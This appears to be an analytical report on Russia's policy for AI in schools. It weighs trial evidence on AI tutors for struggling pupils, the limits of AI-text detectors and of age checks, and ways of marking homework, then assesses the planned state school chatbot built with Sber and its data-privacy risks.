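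Almost every pupil tried Khanmigo, but few used it much. The typical pupil wrote to it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Only one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Many of the rest were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions, clicks on suggested prompts, or replies such as "idk" ("I don't know").

Oreopoulos and Low note that pupils gained about as much as earlier research would predict for Khan Academy without any AI. Most of the gain probably came from exercises at the right level, which Kravtsov also proposed and which ordinary software has been able to supply for years. The teacher's presence got pupils to do the exercises but not to ask for help. A pupil who is completely lost often cannot say what she does not understand. Khan Academy has since redesigned Khanmigo so that it starts the conversation itself.

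Pupils may use an AI tutor more when it is part of a set task. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues, 2026) tested Medly, a platform that marks written answers to science questions and adjusts the difficulty of the questions. Pupils aged about 13 to 15 in England did one half-hour Medly activity a week for four weeks, while a control group revised the same topic in its own way. The Medly group scored 0.33 standard deviations higher.

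The effect was 0.28 for pupils from poorer families and 0.35 for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But poor children are not always low achievers, so this comparison only partly answers whether AI helps pupils who struggle. The true benefit may be smaller, because almost a third of the pupils missed the final test and its questions closely matched the practice.

Two experiments in a Chinese high school also found little effect. Grade 10 pupils got AI feedback on their physics homework for five weeks, and their exam results improved by 0.03 to 0.21 standard deviations, too little to rule out chance. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) includes both experiments in a comparison of 14 randomised studies that tested students without AI afterwards.

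### Can weak pupils judge what AI tells them?

The pupils who most need an explanation may be the least able to check it. If a pupil thinks that 1/2 plus 1/3 is 2/5 and a chatbot makes the same mistake, she will take it as confirmation. She also has more reason to copy its answers than a strong pupil, because more of the homework is too hard for her and each exercise takes her longer.

*Verified, not generated* (2026) cites a similar result in adults, from a trial that gave Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI business mentor. The weaker entrepreneurs did worse and the stronger ones did better, so the average effect was zero. The same could happen in a school without changing its average marks.

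The Roscongress Foundation, which organises the St Petersburg International Economic Forum, reached a related conclusion in a November 2026 report on the costs of AI-generated content. According to RT's *В Росконгрессе назвали два условия полезного применения нейросетей в учёбе* (2026), the foundation's experts think AI benefits pupils only if the software gives hints instead of finished solutions and pupils already have the basic skills of independent thinking they need to check its output. If pupils do need those skills first, that is a problem for Kravtsov, since some pupils struggle because they lack them.

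The first condition has good support. In the Turkish mathematics trial, hints removed the harm that an ordinary chatbot did, though they did not improve exam results. Roscongress cites a Harvard experiment in which, according to Oreopoulos and Low, undergraduates learned about twice as much physics from a purpose-built AI tutor as in a well-taught class. That example is less relevant because Harvard undergraduates are very different from pupils who cannot add fractions.

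The results from Nigeria and Sierra Leone partly support the second condition, since stronger pupils gained more in both. But "only" is too strong. In Nigeria, pupils at every level gained. In Sierra Leone, the straight-line estimate of the gain falls to zero at about 1.3 standard deviations below the average, or roughly the 9th percentile, so most below-average pupils probably gained something. Low marks also don't always mean poor thinking, since a child who has missed a few weeks of school may reason well.

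Strong students may not need software that withholds answers. Contractor and Reyes gave some of their 211 undergraduates at a selective American college access to ordinary ChatGPT while they studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay. On a test taken a week later without AI, these students scored 0.21 standard deviations higher than those who had studied without it. About 61% of those who used AI used it to support their own work, mostly by asking for explanations, while 9% mainly had it do the work for them. A 12-year-old who is behind in mathematics is less likely to ask for explanations rather than answers unprompted, so software that withholds answers matters more for her.

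Schools could teach pupils how to use AI well, but brief training has had mixed results. Among the studies Contractor and Reyes compare, one with 95 undergraduates found a large gain from AI when students followed a structured way of asking questions and almost none when they did not. In another, with 572 students, short written advice on how to learn with ChatGPT made no detectable difference.

### Putting an adult between the pupil and the AI

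A struggling pupil does not need to judge an AI's answer if an adult has already checked it. All the pupils in the Tutor CoPilot trial were behind, and they gained because their tutors could choose the useful suggestions. The tutors often had to simplify the AI's wording for younger children. In the British trial, a qualified teacher took responsibility for every message.

An adult can also check the AI's output in advance. *Verified, not generated* mainly describes a university course in which experts checked AI-made study materials before students saw them. The gains were concentrated among the students with the lowest marks, who never had to write a prompt. The study did not assign its groups at random, so its evidence is weaker than a randomised trial's. University students with low marks may also be well ahead of struggling schoolchildren.

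This arrangement would suit Russian schools, because the ministry already tells teachers to check AI-made material before using it. A teacher could ask a chatbot for fraction exercises at four levels, correct any mistakes and print the exercises. That would give pupils the graded tasks Kravtsov described without any child using a chatbot. But pupils would not get the immediate response to their own mistakes that a live AI tutor gives.

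*The Path to Conversational AI Tutors* (2026), a review of the research, concludes that even models adapted for teaching may not reliably identify what instruction a pupil needs without human oversight.

A teacher alone with a class could not check every message. Conversations in Sierra Leone ran to about 15 messages each, and Gemini presumably wrote half of them. If 15 pairs of pupils each had one conversation in a 45-minute lesson, the teacher would have to approve a message roughly every 24 seconds and could do nothing else. The African teachers instead planned the lesson and walked round the room. The stronger pupils pulled ahead under that looser supervision. In the Tutor CoPilot trial, a human tutor ran every conversation, and pupils who were behind passed more of their end-of-session tests.

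Supervision may not explain all of that contrast, because the trials also differed in country, subject and length. None of them compared AI with a teacher to the same AI without one, so they cannot show how much of the gain came from the teacher. A Russian region could find out fairly cheaply by randomly assigning schools to three groups. Struggling pupils in the first group would use an AI tutor in supervised catch-up lessons, those in the second would use the same tutor alone, and those in the third would have catch-up lessons with a teacher and no AI.

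### Pupils with a diagnosed condition

Kravtsov's ministry also wants teachers to use AI for children with officially confirmed disabilities, though his claim was not about disability. These children's needs vary too much for one answer on whether AI helps them.

Dyslexia makes it hard to read words accurately and fluently. Software that reads a text aloud can help pupils avoid part of the problem. In 2018 Sarah Wood and colleagues combined 22 studies of pupils with reading difficulties and found that read-aloud tools improved their understanding of a text by about 0.35 standard deviations. This improvement came while the software was reading to them, which helps in a history lesson but does not mean that they learned to read better.

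Speech recognition can help with writing in a similar way. In a small American study in 2004, Charles MacArthur and Albert Cavalier found that teenagers with learning disabilities produced better essays when they dictated to a computer than when they wrote by hand, while their classmates without disabilities did not. These tools are much older than ChatGPT. Generative AI can also shorten a passage or replace difficult words, but a pupil with dyslexia may not notice if the simpler version has lost something important.

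There is much less evidence about AI tutors. In the Khanmigo trial, about a tenth of the pupils had dyslexia and more than a quarter were in special education, so the small average gain includes many such pupils. Oreopoulos and Low found no clear differences between groups of pupils, but the trial was only large enough to rule out big differences. Khanmigo also worked through typed messages, which are an awkward way to help pupils who have trouble reading and spelling.

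Pupils with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) often know how to do the work but lose track of it. An AI tool could split an essay into six short steps and remind the pupil to start the next one. But there is better evidence for planning help from people. In 2012 Joshua Langberg and colleagues tested a programme in which school staff taught 47 pupils with ADHD to organise their homework. Parents reported clear improvements, though teachers did not. The pupils in Tennessee rarely asked Khanmigo for help even when it was on the screen, so a planning tool that distracted pupils have to open themselves seems unlikely to help much.

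None of the trials above was designed to study children with a developmental delay, who may learn more slowly in most subjects, so the results offer almost no guidance on these children. A specialist might still use AI to draft a worksheet with one instruction per line and plenty of repetition. The ministry's privacy rules would not let her upload the child's name or diagnosis, so she would describe only the worksheet she needs.

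### Children taught at home

Kravtsov said in November that the Russian-built AI model for schools should support pupils who are falling behind and children who study at home "for objective reasons", according to Коммерсантъ's *Нейросеть вызовут к доске* (2026). That phrase normally refers to illness or disability, rather than a family's choice to homeschool.

These children have an obvious use for an AI tutor because they usually get far fewer hours with a teacher than their classmates do. A child recovering from an operation, for example, may be well enough to study when no teacher is available. The alternative to AI would often be no teaching at all, as it was for the after-school group in Nigeria, so even a mediocre tutor could be an improvement.

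But the evidence is also weakest for use at home. In nearly all the trials with good results for weaker pupils, an adult was in the room or in the chat. Even an AI tutor in Ghana that works through WhatsApp, and so seems well suited to home use, produced its gain of about 0.36 standard deviations in sessions that Oreopoulos and Low describe as taking place at school. A sick child working alone has nobody to notice when the hints confuse her or she gives up.

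The visiting teacher could make up for part of this. If the child has spent the week on fractions with an AI tutor, the teacher can begin the next visit by asking her to solve two new problems on paper and explain each step. This would take about ten minutes and help the teacher decide where to start the lesson.

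## Can a ministry control how pupils use AI?

A ministry can keep AI out of an exam hall and, with more effort, decide how a class uses it. It has very little control over homework, where most of the copying that worries Kravtsov takes place. Its best hope there is to have schools change how they check and mark homework so that pupils gain less by copying.

Kravtsov knows from experience that supervision can work. When he took over Rosobrnadzor in August 2013, exam questions had just leaked onto the internet. The agency tightened security for the 2014 state exam with cameras and metal detectors. It then lowered the minimum mark from 36 to 24 in Russian and from 24 to 20 in mathematics, apparently because too many candidates would otherwise have failed.

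Teachers can also see what pupils do in class, and Russian law has restricted phones in lessons since 2024. At home, a 12-year-old with a phone can ignore the rule about the teacher's consent, and about four in five older pupils already use AI. Kravtsov's answer in November was to set rules and explain the risks to pupils, according to *ИИ вместо уроков* (Демьянова, 2026).

### What detectors get wrong

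Some AI detectors measure how predictable the wording is, since chatbots tend to choose likely words. Others learn from thousands of labelled examples to distinguish human writing from machine writing. Both produce false positives, meaning they flag text a person wrote.

*Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (Ozaman, 2026) tested detectors on Kazakh texts published before ChatGPT existed, including school essays and reports. Free detectors trained on English did badly, and one of them, Desklib, flagged 79.6% of the essays and reports as AI-written. Ozaman also built a detector for Kazakh, which flagged only 0.9% of human texts of all kinds.

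Suppose that 20 pupils in a class of 30 write their own essays and 10 hand in a chatbot's. At the error rates Ozaman measured, a teacher could expect these results on average:

| Detector | Honest pupils flagged, out of 20 | Copiers flagged, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Fakespot (free, trained on English) | 6.7 | 3.5 |
| Desklib (free, trained on English) | 15.9 | 6.9 |
| Ozaman's detector for Kazakh | 0.2 | 8.5 |

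Fakespot would flag about ten pupils, two-thirds of them innocent. Desklib would flag a larger share of the honest pupils than of those who copied, which is worse than picking pupils at random.

The third detector has a low false-positive rate, 0.9%, but its errors add up over a school year. If the class writes 17 essays, the honest pupils hand in 340 in total, which leads to about three false accusations. All of them could fall on one child who writes like a chatbot. Ozaman also chose the detector's settings after seeing test results, so it may do worse on new essays.

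Russian schools can't simply adopt these figures, and few Russian ones exist. Kirichenko (2026), in *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, reviewed 73 papers and found no false-positive rates that covered both formal and translated Russian prose. Kirichenko then had AI models write Russian texts for 45 tasks, varying how the tasks were worded, and scored the texts with four detection methods. Changing the wording made the texts score as less machine-like on three methods and more machine-like on the fourth.

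Kirichenko argues that rigid instructions lead writers to use the regular style that detectors treat as a sign of AI writing. Russian pupils learn a fixed structure and stock phrases for their exam essays, so those who follow them closely may look more suspicious than careless pupils.

The best commercial detectors make far fewer false accusations, at least in English. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) tested two of them, Pangram and GPTZero, on 306 research abstracts from 2013 to 2015, and neither flagged any. But they flagged between 38% and 80% of abstracts that AI had only polished, depending on the detector and the age of the text. They caught fewer than 4% of AI-written versions that had been put through a "humanizer", a program that disguises machine text. A pupil who asks AI to tidy up her own essay may therefore be more likely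 to be flagged than one who has AI write the whole essay and then disguises it.

Turnitin, a detector that many universities use, also had trouble with essays that AI had partly written, though it flagged none of the wholly human ones in a test of 81 samples (Luckhurst, 2026, *Study finds detectors struggle to accurately identify amount of AI content*). Russian is not among the seven languages that Ozaman lists for Turnitin's AI detection.

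Texts that mix pupils' own writing with AI output are likely to be common in Russian schools, because the ministry's guidance lets teachers permit some uses of AI and only forbids pupils from passing off wholly AI-made work as their own. So even a detector that identified AI text perfectly would not show whether a pupil had broken a rule. In their experiment, Contractor and Reyes had a related problem when a detector flagged 6.6% of the text from students who were meant to work without AI. They could not tell how much of that was cheating and how much was detector error.

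Detectors are also no help with much of the homework pupils copy. A correct solution to a quadratic equation looks much the same whether a pupil or an AI wrote it, and short answers contain little text for a detector to analyse. One detector, Fakespot, flagged as AI-written 87.6% of the human texts that Ozaman had cut to 50 words.

### What teachers notice

Teachers are not much better at spotting AI from the text alone. *Do teachers spot AI?* (Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues, 2024) tested 89 trainee teachers and 200 experienced ones on a mixture of essays by pupils and ChatGPT. Neither group could reliably pick out ChatGPT's, and both were overconfident. High-school teachers did better in an earlier Californian experiment, according to UC San Diego's *ChatGPT Tricks Teachers*. When they saw one essay of each kind, they chose correctly about 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected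 from guessing.

People can get better at spotting AI texts with practice. In *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) asked 254 Czech speakers to tell human texts from AI ones. Those who were told after each answer whether they were right became more accurate. Teachers could practise the same way during their AI training, using essays by Russian pupils.

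A class teacher also knows her pupils, an advantage that none of these experiments allowed for. If a boy who has never used a semicolon hands in a page full of them, she has good reason to ask him about it. She should ask before lowering his mark, since his older sister may have helped him.

### Changing homework and marks

Teachers don't have to prove that a pupil copied his homework if homework counts for very little in the term mark. Russian schools mark from 2 to 5, with 5 the best. If homework makes up 40% of the term mark, a pupil who gets 5s for homework copied from a chatbot and 3s in classroom tests averages 3.8, which rounds to a 4. If homework makes up 10%, he averages 3.2 and gets a 3.

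But pupils may stop doing homework if it hardly counts towards their grade, and then they lose the practice that Kravtsov wants to protect. A teacher can address this by starting the lesson with a five-minute quiz of two problems similar to the homework. Pupils who did the homework have an advantage, and the quiz gives everyone more practice in recalling the material.

Questioning five pupils at random, as in the history lesson about Napoleon, has a similar effect. If the teacher does this every week in a class of 30, a pupil who always copies has a five-in-six chance of avoiding questions each time, but only about a 16% chance of doing so for ten weeks. Many teachers would probably accept this. About 41% are willing to let pupils use AI for homework if the pupil can explain the result, and 22% oppose any use by pupils, according to РИА Новости's *СМИ рассказали, сколько учителей используют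 ИИ в своей работе* (2026).

For essays, the safest method is to have pupils write in class. Russian schools already supervise an essay that pupils in grade 11 must pass before they can take the state exam. Pupils in grade 9 must pass an interview in Russian, which takes about 15 minutes per pupil. Interviewing a class of 30 therefore takes about seven and a half hours, which is feasible once a year but not for weekly homework.

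Writing in class takes time from teaching, and some work is too long for it. For a project that lasts a month, Karr and colleagues recommend looking at drafts, the document's revision history and the writer's explanation. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) adds keystroke logs, which record how a text was written. A determined pupil can retype a chatbot's essay slowly, with a few false starts, but that takes much longer than pasting it. Keystroke logs also collect more data about children, so a school should have a good reason to keep them.

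These methods are more promising than detectors because they measure what a pupil can do, whether or not anyone copied. They cost the ministry little money but take up teachers' time.

### Who checks a pupil's age?

At school, teachers know each child's grade and can apply the ministry's age limits. At home, only parents can check, and KP.RU's survey suggests that some pay little attention to how their child studies.

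Chatbots' own age checks are weak. OpenAI sets a minimum age of 13 for ChatGPT, but a child can enter a false date of birth or use a parent's account. The company has also developed software that estimates whether a user is under 18. This may help keep adult content from teenagers, but it will not stop a 14-year-old from using ChatGPT to write a school essay.

National restrictions have not kept children away from foreign chatbots either. OpenAI has never officially offered ChatGPT in Russia, yet the pupils in Kravtsov's open lesson mostly used "the American model", as he put it to Верпета. Even an obedient nine-year-old may break the rule by accident, because search engines now show AI-written answers above the list of websites.

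### Do lessons about AI change behaviour?

The ministry also hopes its new course will persuade pupils not to copy. Kravtsov said in September that he wanted them to understand that copying homework with AI is "not always right" (Мамров, 2026, *Российским школьникам расскажут о рисках использования ИИ*). That is much milder than his language in November, when he spoke of degradation.

Children can learn what a course teaches without changing their behaviour. In the American programme D.A.R.E., police officers visited schools and taught children to refuse drugs. In 1994 Susan Ennett and colleagues combined several evaluations of the programme and found an effect size of 0.42 on what pupils knew about drugs but only 0.06 on whether they used them.

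Lessons about cheating have sometimes worked better. In a randomised trial at an American college, published in 2012, Thomas Dee and Brian Jacob had some students take a short online tutorial about plagiarism before handing in their papers. A little over 3% of papers in the control group contained plagiarism, and the tutorial cut that by about two percentage points. It seems to have worked by teaching students what counted as plagiarism rather than by making them more afraid of getting caught.

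The course is more likely to reduce accidental rule-breaking than deliberate copying. Some pupils may not know whether they can ask a chatbot for an essay plan, and a lesson can clear that up. But a pupil who copies an entire page presumably already knows that the teacher would object.

There is less evidence about AI lessons in particular. Family background may explain part of the PISA result on pupils who had learned to judge AI's answers. Short written advice on learning with ChatGPT has made no detectable difference. A seven-year course could do more than a page of advice, especially if pupils practise on their own homework instead of learning the history of neural networks.

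### Are teachers ready to supervise AI?

About 40% of Russian teachers use AI in their work, according to a figure from the online learning platform Uchi.ru that RIA published on 25 August 2026 via Gazeta.ru. RIA does not report how many teachers took part. Кондратьева reports that in the Lednev Institute's survey, a fifth of teachers use AI regularly and another 37% use it from time to time. The commercial poll by the publisher Prosveshchenie found much wider use, but it included people who do not teach. So most teachers have probably tried AI, and a large minority use it often.

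Using AI to prepare lessons is a different skill from supervising pupils who use it. In the Prosveshchenie poll, 78.1% of teachers and teaching advisers use AI to prepare materials, but only 4.3% use it to check work, give feedback or find typical mistakes, according to the Moskva news agency's *Почти две трети педагогов регулярно используют ИИ*. Most teachers who use AI therefore have little practice in using it to judge pupils' work.

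Many teachers also say they need help. Of the people who answered Prosveshchenie's question about barriers to using AI in teaching, 63.8% named a lack of knowledge and skills. In the Uchi.ru data, 22% of teachers don't know which service to choose and 18% have no time to find out. Only 9% are held back by fear or distrust of the technology, which helps the ministry because training is better at filling gaps in knowledge than at overcoming distrust.

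Teachers' habits may be hard to change, however. The ministry wants schools to prefer Russian services, but *DeepSeek и GigaChat вместо учебников* (CNews, 2026) lists the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek among the three AI tools most popular with teachers, along with the Russian GigaChat and Shedevrum. The article appeared two days after the ministry publicised its guidance, so the teachers polled were not defying it. Repeating the poll next year would show whether teachers had followed the guidance.

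The federal training course could start by having each teacher paste next week's homework into a chatbot. If the answer would earn a 5, the top mark, the teacher could change the task or plan a quiz on it. The exercise takes ten minutes and requires no knowledge of how a neural network works.

### China and South Korea

In May 2025, China published guidelines much like Russia's. Primary pupils may not use open-ended text generators on their own, although teachers may use them in class. Lower secondary pupils may examine the logic of AI output, and upper secondary pupils may use AI for research projects. No pupil may copy AI's answers into homework or exams.

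The Chinese authorities also have more influence over technology companies than most governments do. During the university entrance exam in June 2025, several of the country's most popular chatbots stopped answering questions from photographs. This is a powerful form of control, but it suits an exam that millions of people sit at the same time, whereas homework has no fixed hours. Blocking questions about fractions every evening would also prevent a child who wanted an explanation from getting one.

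China's experience with computer games suggests that even a government with its powers struggles to control what children do at home. In 2019 it limited under-18s to 90 minutes of online games on most days. David Zendle and colleagues studied billions of hours of play and reported in 2023 that they found no credible evidence that heavy gaming fell after the rule. Their data did not separate children from adults, so they could have missed a small effect on children. The study did not test the stricter limit that China imposed in 2021.

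Beijing has required schools to teach at least eight hours of AI a year since September 2025. As in Russia, officials can easily count the hours taught, but the total doesn't show how much pupils copy.

South Korea tried to guide AI use by giving schools an approved product. In March 2025 it introduced AI textbooks in mathematics, English and computer science for certain grades. The textbooks adjusted exercises to each pupil's level. The government had planned to make them compulsory, but after protests from parents and teachers it let schools choose for the first year. About a third of schools took part. Teachers and pupils complained of technical faults and extra work.

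In August 2025, after a change of government, parliament reclassified the software from an official textbook to optional supplementary material. The number of schools using it fell from roughly 4,100 in the first term to 2,100 in the second. Some may have dropped it because funding became less certain, not because the lessons had gone badly. The 2026 school year, which began in March, was the first to start with the software as optional material.

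Russia's guidance is easier to correct than South Korea's textbooks were, because the ministry can rewrite a document in a few weeks. The Korean case is more of a warning for the ministry's planned school model, because a government that pays for and approves software still needs teachers who want to use it.

### The case for rules that pupils can break

The ministry's best reply is that a rule can be useful even if many pupils break it. Since September, a teacher who refuses to accept a chatbot's essay has been able to point angry parents to a federal document instead of defending a personal opinion. Pupils who are unsure what is allowed can ask, and parents who want to set limits at home can start from the document. Kravtsov told Agranovich that teachers need guidance on using AI, and providing it is a more modest aim than stopping every child from copying.

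Rules can also shape what people consider normal. The plagiarism tutorial worked without making students more afraid of punishment, and the ministry could reasonably hope its guidance will work in a similar way. The guidance should cause less of the secrecy that Kokarev expects from a complete ban.

But a written rule is weak if nobody checks that people follow it. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) examined nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme in public policy. Applicants had to sign a statement that they had not used generative AI, but the university did not screen the essays. In the 2025 round, 56% of applicants submitted at least one essay that a detector judged to be mainly AI-written. The detector flagged almost none from before ChatGPT, so false positives are unlikely to explain much of that figure.

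These applicants were adults preparing for public service, who had signed a promise and had a place at stake. Russian schoolchildren doing homework are unlikely to be more scrupulous. The ban may still have reduced AI use, but the study can't show whether it did, because it had no comparison group that was free to use AI. Isley and colleagues also found that applicants with AI-written essays were somewhat less likely to get in than similar applicants without them. But few applicants can have known this, so it can't have deterred many.

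The guidance will probably help most where teachers agree in advance what help is allowed and then ask pupils to explain their work. It is unlikely to make much difference in a school where the head files the document and nothing else changes.

### How to tell whether the guidance is working

The ministry can easily count trained teachers, course hours and pupils who know the rules. None of these would show that children copy less.

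A better measure is the gap between homework marks and marks in supervised tests. Arnold Glass and Mengxue Kang used a similar comparison at an American university before ChatGPT. In 2008, 14% of their students did worse in exams than on the homework, and by 2017 55% did. Many of the later students said they had looked up the homework answers. Russian schools keep electronic registers, so the ministry could calculate the gap for thousands of schools before and after September 2026. It would have to leave out schools that had changed how they mark homework, because stricter marking would also narrow the gap.

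Surveys could help too, if pupils felt safe enough to be honest. In a list experiment, researchers give half the pupils four harmless statements, such as "I walked to school today", and ask only how many are true. The other half get the same four plus "I handed in homework written by AI this month". If the first group averages 2.1 and the second 2.6, about half the pupils handed in AI-written homework that month, though no individual pupil has admitted it. With 1,000 pupils in each half, the margin of error would be around nine percentage points, so the ministry would need several thousand to detect a modest change from one year to the next.

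The Higher School of Economics study predates the guidance, so repeating it in May 2027 with the same questions would show how pupils' habits had changed. The comparison could not establish that the guidance caused the change, because chatbots will have changed too.

The ministry can also directly compare the schools piloting the new course with other schools, but only until the others start it in January. A short supervised test and an anonymous survey in both groups before the New Year holiday would give the ministry some evidence on whether the lessons affect copying. Unless it chose the pilot schools at random, it would need to compare them with schools that had similar results before November.

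## Would a Russian school model be safer and better than foreign chatbots?

The Ministry of Education also plans to give pupils a different chatbot, a "sovereign" AI model (one under Russian control) that it is designing with the bank Sber. Such a model could keep children's data away from foreign companies and follow the Russian curriculum more closely than ChatGPT does. But it would also make that data easier for the Russian state to get, and in history lessons it would probably repeat the government's account. Nobody can yet test how well it teaches, because it isn't finished.

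### What exists so far

On 5 October 2026 Alexei Morozov, a computer science teacher from the Tver region who had won the Teacher of the Year contest, suggested an AI model for education to President Putin. Putin supported him, and Kravtsov promised to build the model without letting education become simpler, Васильева (2026) reported in the parliament's newspaper. Morozov wanted a model trained on common curricula, textbooks and verified content that would help teachers make presentations and other lesson materials, according to Кадиева (2026) in the same paper.

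By 11 November the plan had grown to include support for pupils who are behind and children who study at home, Kravtsov told journalists. The model would run on a protected network, contain only proven methods and reliable information, and be tested before any decision to adopt it, according to Коммерсантъ. The expanded product is much harder to get right, because a child alone at home may believe a bad explanation, whereas a teacher can correct a bad slide before the lesson.

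Kravtsov and Sber's head, German Gref, signed an agreement to build the model on 15 November, at a working session in Moscow for more than 100 people from 20 regions. One purpose of the session was to choose tools for the model's concept and technical specification, according to the local news site В городе N (2026), so the ministry had not yet finished describing what it wanted. Participants tried a platform under development, and Gref said that GigaChat, Sber's existing chatbot, would be the basis of the school version. Life.ru reports that Morozov liked how the platform handled teaching materials but thought its answers needed an extra ethical check.

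There is therefore a general-purpose Russian chatbot and an early platform, but no finished school model. Some headlines suggested otherwise. *«Такой нет в мире»* (Монахова, 2026) announced in its headline that Russia had "created" the model, but its subheading said the ministry expected to create it.

The date has also slipped. In November Kravtsov expected to present the model by the end of the school year, or even earlier. On 6 December he told РИА Новости that the presentation would be in September 2027. Two days later, Учительская газета's *С 1 сентября 2027 года российские школы перейдут на суверенный искусственный интеллект* (2026) reported him saying the model would be in schools from 1 September. Antipov (2026) points out in *Звонок, урок, VPN. Россия готовит школьников к жизни без ChatGPT* that a presentation in September does not mean every school will have the model by then. The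 ministry has not disclosed the model's cost or technical details, or whether pupils will be able to use it at home without a teacher.

According to Коммерсантъ, Kravtsov has suggested testing the model at Sirius, a centre in Sochi for gifted children. In the trials in Nigeria and Sierra Leone, stronger pupils gained more from AI, so good results at Sirius would be a poor guide to how the model helps a pupil who is stuck on fractions. A few ordinary schools in Morozov's region would make a better test.

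### Is it the first of its kind?

Kravtsov says nothing like the model exists anywhere, and Gref says Russia is the first country to create a specialised AI model for school education. Both claims are too strong. Google introduced LearnLM, a family of models adapted for teaching, in 2024, and the pupils in the British tutoring trial used it. South Korea put AI textbooks into schools in 2025.

The closest match to what Kravtsov described may be NSWEduChat, a chatbot built by the education department of New South Wales, Australia. In 2025 the department opened it to state-school pupils from year 5. It filters unsuitable content, asks guiding questions instead of writing the homework, and keeps pupils' data inside the department's systems.

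Russia might still be the first country to offer all its schools a chatbot built on a domestic model and the state's own textbooks. NSWEduChat relies on commercial models from abroad, and LearnLM belongs to a company that sells it internationally. But being first would not help pupils learn, and the ministry could save time by studying what went wrong elsewhere.

### The case for building one

A Russian school model could match what pupils see in class. Russian textbooks write the tangent of an angle as *tg*, while a foreign chatbot may write *tan*. More importantly, a model connected to the curriculum could explain a speed problem to a grade 5 pupil without algebra the class hasn't learned yet. A pupil can ask ChatGPT for the same kind of explanation, but has to know what to ask for.

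A Russian model could also solve a problem in the ministry's guidance, which encourages teachers to use AI to spot struggling pupils but tells them not to upload marks or pupils' work. Gref wants to connect the model to the information systems that schools already use. If the network is secure, the software could detect that a pupil has failed three tests on fractions without a teacher sending those marks to an outside company.

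Dependence on foreign suppliers is another reasonable worry. A school that built its lessons around an American chatbot could suddenly lose access because of sanctions or a change in company policy. Elena Yampolskaya, an adviser to Putin, wants the education model to be technologically independent, with its own underlying model and its data stored in Russia, according to Ведомости.

Not every Russian product would meet her condition. Yandex said in 2025 that it had used the weights of Qwen, a Chinese model, as the starting point for training YandexGPT 5 Pro, one of its main models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can keep using them. Yandex's model would therefore keep working if the Chinese developer withdrew, though it might become harder for Yandex to improve.

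Finally, a free national service would reach families who cannot pay for a subscription or don't know how to get round restrictions. Kravtsov says he wants every child to get a good education wherever they live. A village pupil without a chemistry teacher has more to gain from such a service than a Moscow pupil with a private tutor.

### What foreign companies do with children's chats

Kravtsov's main argument is about personal data. Аргументы и Факты reported on 11 November that his open lesson with Gref launched the trial of the new AI course. He later told Верпета that the pupils at the lesson mostly used "the American model" and did not understand that their personal data leaks and that someone could use it to harm them when they grow up.

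This was in effect a show of hands in one lesson, and few 12-year-olds would have a good answer for a minister about the long-term consequences of data leaks. Gref also had an interest in the subject, since his bank makes a rival chatbot and signed the agreement with the ministry four days after the report of the lesson. Kravtsov is probably right that pupils know little about the risks, since even among adults, few read the terms of the services they use.

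The companies' terms give him some support. In 2025 OpenAI required users to be at least 13 and to have a parent's permission if they were under 18. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, required users to be at least 18. Google let children under 13 use Gemini only through an account that a parent managed. OpenAI trained its models on conversations from personal accounts unless the user switched this off, but by default it did not train on conversations from its school and business versions. Google warned that human reviewers might read some conversations.

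Deleting a chat did not always remove it either. In 2025 an American court ordered OpenAI to keep deleted conversations for several months as evidence in a lawsuit brought by the *New York Times*.

Training a model on a chat does not necessarily expose it, though. Models can sometimes reproduce text from their training data, but mostly passages that appear many times, so one child's question about percentages is very unlikely to resurface. The stored copy of the conversation is a bigger risk, because a hacker or a court may get hold of it. The danger also depends on what the child writes. Homework reveals little, but teenagers also ask chatbots about their health, their parents and their love lives.

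None of these three companies officially offers its chatbot in Russia. Pupils get round this with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes them appear to be in another country, or with Telegram bots and websites that resell access. A VPN provider can usually see which service a pupil visits but can't read the chat, which is encrypted. A reseller receives the question in readable form, so an unknown person may keep a copy. Pupils who use a reseller also miss any protection the original company offers teenagers.

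A legal Russian service would remove that middleman. This argument is stronger than Kravtsov's because it holds even if OpenAI handles data perfectly. The risk extends to Chinese services too. DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot popular with Russian teachers, works in Russia without a VPN and stores its users' data in China.

Russian law requires companies that collect Russians' personal data to keep it in databases in Russia, and since July 2025 it has explicitly forbidden them to collect it into databases abroad. Parents generally have to give consent for a young child. A school that told a class to register with ChatGPT would probably be breaking these rules. But the rules apply to organisations, and do little to stop a child from typing his own name and address into a chatbot at home.

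### Who could read the chats in a Russian system

Storing pupils' conversations in Russia protects them from foreign companies, but whoever runs the school model could still read them unless the designers prevent it. Teachers or parents might have access too. Such access could help a child who writes about suicide, but it could also discourage children from asking anything embarrassing.

Access by the security services is a more serious concern. Since July 2018 Russian law has required telecoms companies and many online services to store the content of users' messages and make it available to the FSB, the domestic security service. In 2019 the news outlet RBC reported that the FSB had demanded encryption keys from Yandex for its email and file storage. The ministry has not announced what rules will apply to the school model.

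What a child writes or draws at school can have serious consequences for a Russian family. In 2022 Masha Moskalyova, a 12-year-old in the town of Yefremov, drew an anti-war picture in an art lesson, and the head of her school called the police. Officers looked at her father's social media posts, and in 2023 a court sentenced him to two years in prison for discrediting the army. Masha spent several weeks in a state shelter. A stored chat could start a similar case, and an automatic search could find it among millions of others. OpenAI might handle the same chat carelessly, but it has no power to arrest the child's parents.

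This makes no difference for the large majority of homework questions, but it matters for pupils who ask about the war, religion or sexuality, and they cannot always know which questions are safe. Kravtsov fears that somebody will use children's data against them when they grow up. That fear applies at least as much to a state system that keeps a record of a child's questions from grade 5 to grade 11.

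Sber's role raises another problem because it is Russia's largest bank, and today's pupils will be asking it for loans in ten years. A lender could be interested in which applicants struggled with percentages or rarely finished a task at school. Nothing suggests that Sber plans to use pupils' data this way, but its contract with the ministry could easily include a clear ban.

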